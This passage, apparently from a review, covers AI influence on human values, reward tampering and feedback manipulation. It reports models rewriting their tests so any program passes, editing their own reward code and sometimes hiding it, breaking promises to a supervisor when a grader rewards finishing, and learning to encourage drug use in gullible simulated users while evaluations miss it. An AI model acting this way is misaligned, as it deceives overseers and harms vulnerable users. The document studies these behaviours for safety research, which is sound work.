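Philosophers faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. Derek's story is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In the book's second part, *Rationality and time*, Parfit (1984) argues against the self-interest theory of rationality, which tells people to make their lives go as well as possible overall. The theory gives supreme importance to differences between people but no weight to differences between times, and Parfit argues that this combination is unstable. If I may ignore a desire because it isn't mine, perhaps I may also ignore one because it isn't mine now. This leads towards a present-aim theory, on which people should act on what they want now. If the time of a desire is irrelevant, perhaps its owner is too, which leads towards morality.

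Someone who wanted to be a poet for decades and then lost all interest does not seem to have much reason to write poems today. If desires no longer give a person reasons to act once they are gone, it is unclear why desires the person does not yet have should do so. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to their initial-reward objective, and the theory has the same problem with Derek.

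Later work deals with decisions that change the values by which people would judge them, such as whether to become a parent. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that this change leaves such decisions without a firm rational basis. L. A. Paul calls the experiences that follow personally transformative. Agnes Callard's work on aspiration is more hopeful. It describes people working rationally towards values they don't yet fully hold, though in a way that standard decision theory can't describe.

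A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed their values. The test has the same flaw as the final-reward objective, because it judges an intervention by the values that the intervention produced.

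Asking people both before and after seems like an easy repair. Pettigrew shows that it fails too, with a case called Unhappy Parent.

| Who is judging | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The person before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| The person after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| The person after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Every version of this person prefers parenthood, so a nudge towards it passes the before-and-after test. But adoption takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. ParetoUD generalises this test and would allow the nudge for the same reason, so it is too lenient here, although it is too strict in Diana's case.

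Pettigrew's solution is that people should judge by a weighted average of the values of their different selves. If the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, parenthood is worth $0.75 \times 128 + 0.25 \times 12 = 99$, less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the new parent who comes to love the child, Pettigrew supposes that parenthood is worth 8 before and 128 after, and that the child-free life is worth 12. The same weights then give parenthood $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 128 = 38$, more than 12, so this nudge becomes legitimate. Any weight above 1/30 on the future self would be enough.

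That result is worrying if the test is applied to a persuasive agent, because a future self who scores an outcome highly enough can justify almost anything. With the same weights, a life of conspiracy theories is worth $0.75 \times (-100) + 0.25 \times 100 = -50$ per step to Bob, compared with 10 for inaction. If influenced Bob's score rose from 100 to 500, the average would be +50, more than inaction. Pettigrew would let Bob give no weight to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent, and less to one he can't recognise as himself. These limits are sensible, but Pettigrew also admits that people often haven't decided on their weights when they are nudged.

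The disagreement depends on whether one can compare how strongly different versions of a person feel. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, yet a real-time maximiser influences the person because the changed person scores both options higher. Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect the unanimous preference. In Unhappy Parent, Pettigrew overrules a unanimous preference on the grounds that the life as a whole becomes much worse. Anyone who accepts both verdicts needs to explain why a large drop in how much someone values their life counts and a large rise does not.

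### Standards for legitimate influence

Many critics of the fixed-reward view think we can still tell which changes in values are legitimate. Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Charlie's chatbot violates the second requirement by keeping him as he is. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, and in particular on how far people direct it themselves, so two people may both come to love jazz, but only one of them legitimately. This criterion works less well when a person deliberately binds a future self who will disagree, since it is then unclear whose direction counts.

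Another option is to ask whether people endorse the change. Replying to Parfit, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person needs no deep metaphysical fact to be one agent over time, because they are unified by a principle of choice that they regard as expressing themselves. On this view, a change that people can endorse by their own principle is more plausibly their own. But an AI agent that can change people's desires may also be able to change that principle.

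Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with other limits. Their agent tries to improve the person's well-being over time, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions. The person must endorse the outcome at the end, and the agent must not set their short-term wants against their deeper values. When the agent is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. Two further conditions limit how far it may change their preferences and beliefs:

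$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

In the first constraint, $d$ measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the total influence the designers allow. The second constraint requires that factual errors not grow, where $b_t$ stands for the beliefs that shape the person's preferences and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far those beliefs are from the evidence.

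The endorsement condition has the same weakness as final reward, since Bob would endorse his conversion once he had been influenced. The condition on beliefs is more promising because it separates Bob, who gets false beliefs from conspiracy theories, from Diana, who can be nudged to exercise without acquiring any. Carroll and colleagues showed that no rule could distinguish the two cases using only states, actions and rewards, but the accuracy of beliefs is additional information. The condition helps only when the influence works through factual error, so it misses cases like the person who becomes a poet and hates it without being wrong about any facts.

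The limit on influence compares only average preferences, so an agent that is equally likely to push someone strongly to the left or to the right produces an average shift of zero and stays within any budget. The coin-flip learning process was unriggable for much the same reason. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues' definition does, would reveal this influence. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to choose the budget and the baseline, and they grant that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone is already addicted or violent.

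Researchers have begun to turn standards for the process of value change into criteria that can be checked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, gives criteria for when a model has distorted a user's values. It does not count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the model's view and feels that the new position represents them, or if the user's values change naturally after the model corrects a factual mistake. These criteria would sort many ordinary cases sensibly. But users judge whether the new position represents them after their values have changed, so skilful influence could produce that feeling.

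Other work safeguards the conversation between the person and the system instead. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to help users reflect on what they value before the system learns a reward from their answers. This may give more considered feedback, but the model also influences users as it guides their reflection. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or revise their ends. An outsider can check some of these conditions without deciding which values are right. Alice's assistant would do badly on them if it hid the health risks from her, but it could meet them if it told her the truth and she still chose the fast food.

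A third source of standards is what people say they will accept. In the survey analysis *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias from designers, companies or governments. These norms can guide a product, but they may also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and studies how strongly aligned systems interact with changing conditions and with the ties between people. The inaction baseline is harder to define at that scale, because people who never use an assistant may still pick up values from others that an assistant helped to form.

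Carroll and colleagues do not think designers must wait for a complete theory. People help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without agreeing on whether a person's earlier or later values should take priority. But friends and teachers usually affect only a few people, who can often see what is being done and object. An assistant with millions of users would need some other way to detect when its help had gone wrong.

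## Whether trained agents tamper with their own reward

Designers would need few of these safeguards if training never produced agents that look for ways to influence their reward. An agent in rocks and diamonds has an incentive to flip a switch, but we can't infer from this what a trained agent will do when it discovers a switch it has never used. Researchers disagree about this, partly because quite different behaviour can look like reward seeking.

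Reward-seeking concerns why an agent acts, while gaming and tampering describe what it does to get its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A grader here is any process that scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of tests.

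An agent can show one of these behaviours without the others. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that habitually skips difficult tests. This model games its reward, but it may do so without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeker may instead do every task honestly as long as it believes the grader rewards honesty.

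### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If its designers send it a high reward whenever a house is clean, two hypotheses explain every reward it has received. The reward could depend on how clean the house is (the distal hypothesis) or on the number that arrives at the agent's input (the proximal hypothesis).

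In ordinary work the two hypotheses make the same predictions. The agent can distinguish them only by making the number high while the house is dirty. It then observes a high reward, as the proximal hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. The agent therefore has a reason to take control of the number.

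It doesn't have to believe the proximal hypothesis at the start. Say it gives that hypothesis a probability of 10%, earns 0.6 per step by cleaning, and would earn 1 per step by controlling the number if the hypothesis is right. Finding out costs 5. With $n$ steps left, the test is worth

$$0.1 \times 0.4\,n - 5,$$

which is positive once $n$ exceeds 125. With 1,000 steps left, the agent expects to gain 35. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead would not run the test, and a short planning horizon is one of the safeguards that Cohen and colleagues discuss.

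The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It generates hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap, whichever is right.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, it can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
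6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The third assumption is open to question. Cohen has acknowledged that an agent that had only ever seen chess boards would probably favour the simple explanation that reward comes from winning. But an agent that works in the real world already models computers and people, so it needs little extra to represent the proximal hypothesis. Designers could also build in a bias towards the intended explanation. A direct learner avoids this form of the problem if its designers have correctly specified how feedback relates to the hidden reward.

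The argument assumes a very capable agent, so experiments on weak agents can't refute it. A gridworld agent that doesn't tamper with its reward may simply not have discovered that it could.

### The argument that reward only shapes the agent

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is a mistake to assume trained agents pursue reward. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which a reward makes the computations that led to the rewarded action more likely to run again. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens the computations it used to recognise the rubbish and reach for it. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and acted on them.

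Suppose the robot later learns that it could get reward by pressing a button. By then it has its own goal of putting rubbish away. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin, so the robot has a reason to leave the button alone. This is how a TI-considering agent reasons, although nobody designed the robot to be one.

Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but it may never produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish away. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

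Turner concedes that trained agents may place some weaker value on reward, as some people do. He also concedes that an agent that happens to press the button early in training will learn to press it more, so designers should keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The argument may also depend on the algorithm. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by searching for the actions that its own model predicts will bring the most reward.

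Cohen's reply to Turner begins with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out early what produces reward in each game and then do that. An agent that is good at this is already deliberately looking for sources of reward, and it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere. This is a serious point about agents trained on many unfamiliar tasks, as today's language models are. But it doesn't quite show that they would tamper with their reward, since an agent can work out how a game awards points without wanting to change how the points are awarded.

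Both sides expect reward gaming, because training strengthens any exploit an agent stumbles on. Both also expect an agent to tamper if it has already been rewarded for tampering in training. They disagree about a capable agent that has never been rewarded for tampering and then learns that it could tamper. Cohen and colleagues predict that it will investigate and take control. They expect agents to do this more readily if they are more capable or plan further ahead. Turner predicts that the agent will mostly carry on with its task.

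Even a clear case of tampering would not show which side is right, because an agent could tamper without seeking reward. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that an agent would probably want control of the button anyway, to keep its values from being changed in ways it would not endorse.

### Small agents with a reset action

Recent experiments with small agents show that tampering can ruin learning even when it is a poor way to collect reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer trained agents with PPO in small grid worlds. In the main one, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its three artificial needs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, grow over time, and it relieves them by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Its total drive is

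$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

and at each step it receives the fall in $D$ as a reward, on top of the reward for reaching the goal. Every need starts at 0.5, so $D$ starts at 0.75. Over an episode the falls and rises cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. No policy can therefore collect more than 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does.

Without the action that resets the needs to zero, 71 of 80 agents learned to solve DoorKey. With it, only 2 of 80 did. In a second world, 20 of 20 agents learned the task without the action and 0 of 20 learned it with the action.

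All 80 DoorKey agents with the reset action met Metoyer's criterion for tampering, but this means little because the criterion required only one reset per episode, and these agents failed so often that their episodes lasted more than 600 steps. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps. In two of the four training settings, the trained agents used the reset less often than that. Metoyer's more cautious summary is that the agents never learned the task and kept behaving almost at random.

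The trained agents also scored poorly on their own reward. The best policy tampers a little and still does the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that an agent could reset its needs once or twice, still reach the goal, and collect a total discounted reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents collected about 0.7 and mostly failed at the task.

One plausible explanation is that an agent whose needs are already low gets almost nothing for picking up the key or opening the door, so it loses the small rewards that would have led it to the goal. This can't be the full explanation, because agents with no artificial needs, and therefore no such small rewards, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with a free reset solved it in only one under the same settings.

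Charging for each reset fixed the problem:

| Cost per reset | Agents that solved the task | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A designer can impose such a charge only on tampering that the system recognises, which is easy when tampering is a single labelled action.

Metoyer wrote the formula for the needs in this experiment by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a reward chosen by automated search would be more robust. The search tried 240 versions of a similar reward, which differed in how much they rewarded seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or operating a door or box. One of the two versions it selected also helped agents in a world not used in the search. But when Metoyer retrained agents on this reward in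 DoorKey, 20 of 20 solved the task without a free reset action and 4 of 20 with it. The agents with the reset collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost exactly the maximum of 0.640, and learned less than agents that had no such reward.

The worlds used in the search had no reset action, so the search could not select for rewards that resist one. The same limit applies to any reward that designers select by testing. If the tests don't include an exploit, good results don't show how well the reward will resist it.

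These results fit Turner's account better than Cohen's. The agents used PPO, could reset their needs from the first step of training, and received reward when they did. Turner also expects tampering under these conditions, and nothing suggests that the agents worked out where their reward came from. Their rewards involved no human feedback, so the experiments are evidence about feedback tampering only by analogy. REALab's simulated approval scores are somewhat closer to human feedback, and the ordinary learners tampered there too.

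### Language models that can edit their grader

Unlike these agents, a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning when its own reinforcement learning begins. The best-known early test is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, on which the model was never trained, it could edit a copy of the code for its own reward.

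The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. Its true rate is therefore very unlikely to be above 3 in 100,000, so the training sequence raised the rate at least fortyfold. Training the model to stop agreeing with users too readily lowered the rate substantially but not to zero, and ordinary training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

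This result gives some support to both sides. The model tampered although it had never been rewarded for doing so, so habit alone doesn't explain the tampering. But it left the reward code alone in more than 99.8% of trials, even though every stage of its training had rewarded cheating. Anthropic had also told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan in, which should have made tampering more likely. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the low rate is not a good guide to current behaviour.

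In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small open models, with three and four billion parameters, on programming problems where tampering could increase their reward. The models received a reward of 0.5 if a program compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody suggested it.

Both models went through the same phases in all five runs. For about ten training steps they often rewrote the tests, but their programs still failed because the new tests contained real checks. Then they mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and this soon became their most common behavior.

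Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to tampering because they earned too little honest reward. When given easier problems, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to tampering, but the weaker model still went back to it. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to tampering sooner.

The training algorithm helps to explain this. It scores each attempt against others at the same problem, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight tampers successfully and earns 3.5, while the other seven only compile and earn 0.5. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.99, so the tampering attempt scores about 2.6. If four of the other seven had solved the problem honestly and also earned 3.5, it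 would have scored only about 0.8. The rarer honest success is, the more strongly training reinforces each successful act of tampering, whether or not the model has reward as a goal.

Wu and Tang also looked in the models' internal activity for signs of their reasoning. They compared pairs of general sentences to find patterns associated with taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an evaluator will check the work. The shortcut pattern distinguished tampering from other attempts almost perfectly, while the other two were less closely associated with tampering. This is some evidence that the models were opportunistic and not thinking about their grader, but the shortcut pattern may accompany tampering without causing it.

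Wu and Tang then used the shortcut pattern to discourage tampering. If an attempt's shortcut score is $z$ standard deviations above the group average, training subtracts $2z$ from its reward. At $z = 1.5$, successful tampering that would have earned 3.5 earns 0.5, no more than a program that only compiles. They report that this suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the pattern from the model's activity as it wrote. The effect might not last under longer training, because a model could also escape the penalty by tampering in ways that produce a lower shortcut score. They point out that it is usually simpler to deny an agent permission to edit its tests.

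Models also cheat in settings where their developers hoped they wouldn't. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, which detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model had obtained information about a task's hidden tests, which counts as gaming because the tests stayed the same. Some training versions of OpenAI's o3 model were also gaming when they looked for and read the grader, which they did in up to a third of samples on some evaluations.

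Gaming may still make tampering more likely later. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and others that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more in unrelated situations. On one interpretation, the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. Developers can partly counter this with inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between the behaviour they ask for and the behaviour they reward, but the training can still generalise badly.

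### Testing whether a model seeks reward

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated an invented fact as true. They didn't simply state the fact in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise that it was being tested.

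A single new belief turned out not to be enough. When a model learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style and adopted that style, it might have assumed that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader $G$ and another party $D$ (the users, for example, or OpenAI's leadership) opposite preferences about some behaviour $f$. They gave a second copy of the model the same beliefs with the preferences swapped, and measured

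$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$ under each pair of beliefs. A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the other party scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On a version that another organisation had trained to hack its rewards, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

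The main results come from o3 at several points in its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more responsive to stated preferences in general.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task, so it could finish only by breaking the promise.

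| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the agent's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. The version from late in training broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewards finishing. In this test, it was apparently dishonest by default and became honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

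This result challenges Turner's position, because the model's beliefs about reward guided its behaviour, and more training strengthened this effect. The original essay did not rule out such a result, since Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Turner has since acknowledged that such a model already has a concept of reward that training can strengthen, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

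But the experiment doesn't show that reward is the model's overriding goal. The model that broke its promise also completed its task, so the experiment didn't test which it would choose if the task and the reward conflicted. It also didn't tamper with the grader. o3 did what it expected would earn a good reward, whereas Cohen's agent would change the reward value itself.

The measurement has other weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets of documents for length and tone, but they can't rule out that something else in the text favoured one party. In some settings the models seldom recalled the beliefs they had learned. The trend varied between evaluations. Versions of o3 without safety training also provide little direct evidence of how a released model behaves. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests inserting the belief into the model's written reasoning instead.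 That would take fewer resources, but it would miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

### What models write about reward and training

Some models reason openly about their graders. In one of several examples that Højmark and colleagues picked for their clarity, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4, giving up the task for the reward. OpenAI has published similar reasoning from a test about falsifying a survey, where a model wrote about how to "maximize final reward" and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

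A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its motives. A model that mentions reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward as a means to something else, as when a model that expects training to change its goals seeks high scores to protect its current ones. Such a model would behave well throughout training but have no reason to continue once its scores stopped mattering. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any interaction led one model to reason at great length about what the environment was really testing, and that this reasoning supports nearly any interpretation.

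Models can also act on such beliefs without writing them down. The two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such an action without mentioning a grader. Researchers have therefore begun to monitor models' internal activity. According to documents cited by Højmark and colleagues, one such monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

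The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger because it comes from an intervention. Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore helped the model get reward, though not necessarily by tampering.

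Awareness of grading could also make alignment training less effective. If a model misbehaves because it thinks the grader will approve, a penalty may teach it only that graders disapprove in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Schoen and others (2025), who found that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

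### An experiment to separate the predictions

Anthropic's 2024 test comes closest to the situation on which the two sides disagree, but it had rewarded the model for related cheating and couldn't reveal why the model edited the code. A better experiment would combine that opportunity to tamper with the method of Højmark and colleagues:

1. Researchers train several models of increasing capability with ordinary reinforcement learning. They never reward tampering or tell the models to maximise reward.
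2. They use synthetic documents to teach one copy of each model that a certain action raises its recorded reward whether or not it does the task. A second copy learns that the action has no effect on the reward.
3. On many kinds of task, each copy chooses between finishing the task without reward and taking the action while leaving the task undone.
4. The researchers repeat the test with models that believe the recorded reward will, or will not, be used to train them further.

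The second copy shows how often a model takes the action while exploring or by mistake. The last step shows whether the model takes it to get reward or to protect its goal.

| Motive | If the reward will train the model | If the reward is only recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | Raises the reward | Raises the reward |
| Protects its present goal | May change the reward to prevent unwanted training | Leaves the reward alone |
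| Wants to do the task | Does the task | Does the task |

Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that the more capable models, at least, should fall in the first row, and that they should tamper more when they plan further ahead and when they lose less by trying the action. Turner's account implies that nearly all models should fall in the other two rows. Turner has proposed a demanding threshold for rejecting this account: a model must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, try to influence the reward signal itself, and have acquired this tendency from standard training. With 300 independent trials per condition, roughly the number used for each figure in the promise test, researchers could measure a rate near 70% to within about five percentage points.

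If models passed the threshold, Turner's prediction would be false. If they all did their tasks, the result would be less conclusive, because Cohen and colleagues could reply that none was advanced enough to meet their assumptions. The trend across models would therefore matter more than any single tampering rate. Their reply would be hard to defend if the rate stayed near zero while the models became much better at planning and forming hypotheses.

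To study feedback tampering, the experiment would also need a reward model that keeps learning from ratings, and an action that changes the ratings instead of a stored number. Scripted raters could supply the ratings at first, so the researchers would know what each rating would have been without the agent's influence.

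## Whether agents learn to manipulate the people who give feedback

Researchers have looked for signs that language models and recommender systems manipulate the people they learn from, but "manipulation" can mean several things.

Suppose users show a chatbot weak business plans and then rate its replies. They may already rate praise above criticism, so a chatbot trained on their ratings learns to praise without changing their standards. Alternatively, months of praise may lead users to dislike criticism they would once have welcomed. Or the chatbot may learn to recognise the users who believe any compliment, flatter only them, and advise everyone else honestly.

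| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Feedback favours pleasing answers | Ratings of agreeing and disagreeing answers, in cases where someone has checked whether the user is right |
| The agent changes what people approve of | Ratings of the same answers by the same people before and after they use the agent, compared with people who used a different one |
| The agent picks out susceptible people | Its replies to the same request from people whose susceptibility someone has measured separately |

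To blame training on feedback for any of these, researchers also need a version of the agent that didn't have that training.

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user it should correct, can be either gaming or tampering. The model is gaming its ratings if it exploits a preference for agreement that its raters already have. It is tampering with the feedback if its flattery makes the raters worse judges of its answers, because its designers relied on that judgement.

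### How far ratings favour agreement

A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three public datasets of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's grades matched the researchers' majority verdict on 92% of 299 test answers.

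Raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in the HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. When raters favoured agreement, it was often appropriate. However, when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Raters' preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

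Even a weak taste can matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model. In a simple case, the original model agrees with a mistaken user with probability $p$, and every agreeing answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than every correction. If $\kappa$ is the weight on reward relative to the penalty, the ideal trained model agrees with probability

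$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\kappa\Delta}}{p\,e^{\kappa\Delta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives $\Delta = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. A model that originally agreed in 20% of cases would then agree in 23% when $\kappa = 1$ and 65% when $\kappa = 10$. Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimisation, which favours the few answers with the highest scores. If most agreeing answers score badly but a few score extremely well, mild optimisation reduces sycophancy and strong optimisation increases it.

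Shapira and colleagues then tested existing reward models on factual questions where the user leaned towards a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When they had a model produce several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, the selected replies were more sycophantic than the model's usual replies on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

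They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, and in the example above it would be 0.2. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia questions but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with their sister.

### Training on simulated users

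The clearest evidence of targeting comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, the algorithm made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely. The experiments covered about 128,000 starting situations in four settings.

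| Setting | What raised the simulated user's ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Having tried the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
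| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

Real users probably wouldn't all approve of a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising the others appropriately. The users who rewarded harmful replies had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on telling the model this. The trained model also responded differently to two versions of the same user that differed only in character traits.

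Developers who track average satisfaction could miss this. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice satisfies 98% of users, while a model that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice satisfies 100%. Training rewards the difference, but average satisfaction rises by only two percentage points.

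Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

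Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Extra safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the model almost always used it to justify the harmful replies as good for the user.

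The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't measure how many such people exist. It does show that a model can learn to find them through training if they exist. It provides little evidence about changing what people approve of, because most of the simulated users had fixed tastes. The advice setting comes closest, since the model persuaded users to do something that then improved the ratings they gave. But Williams and colleagues made the risky action turn out pleasantly, a setup they call unrealistic.

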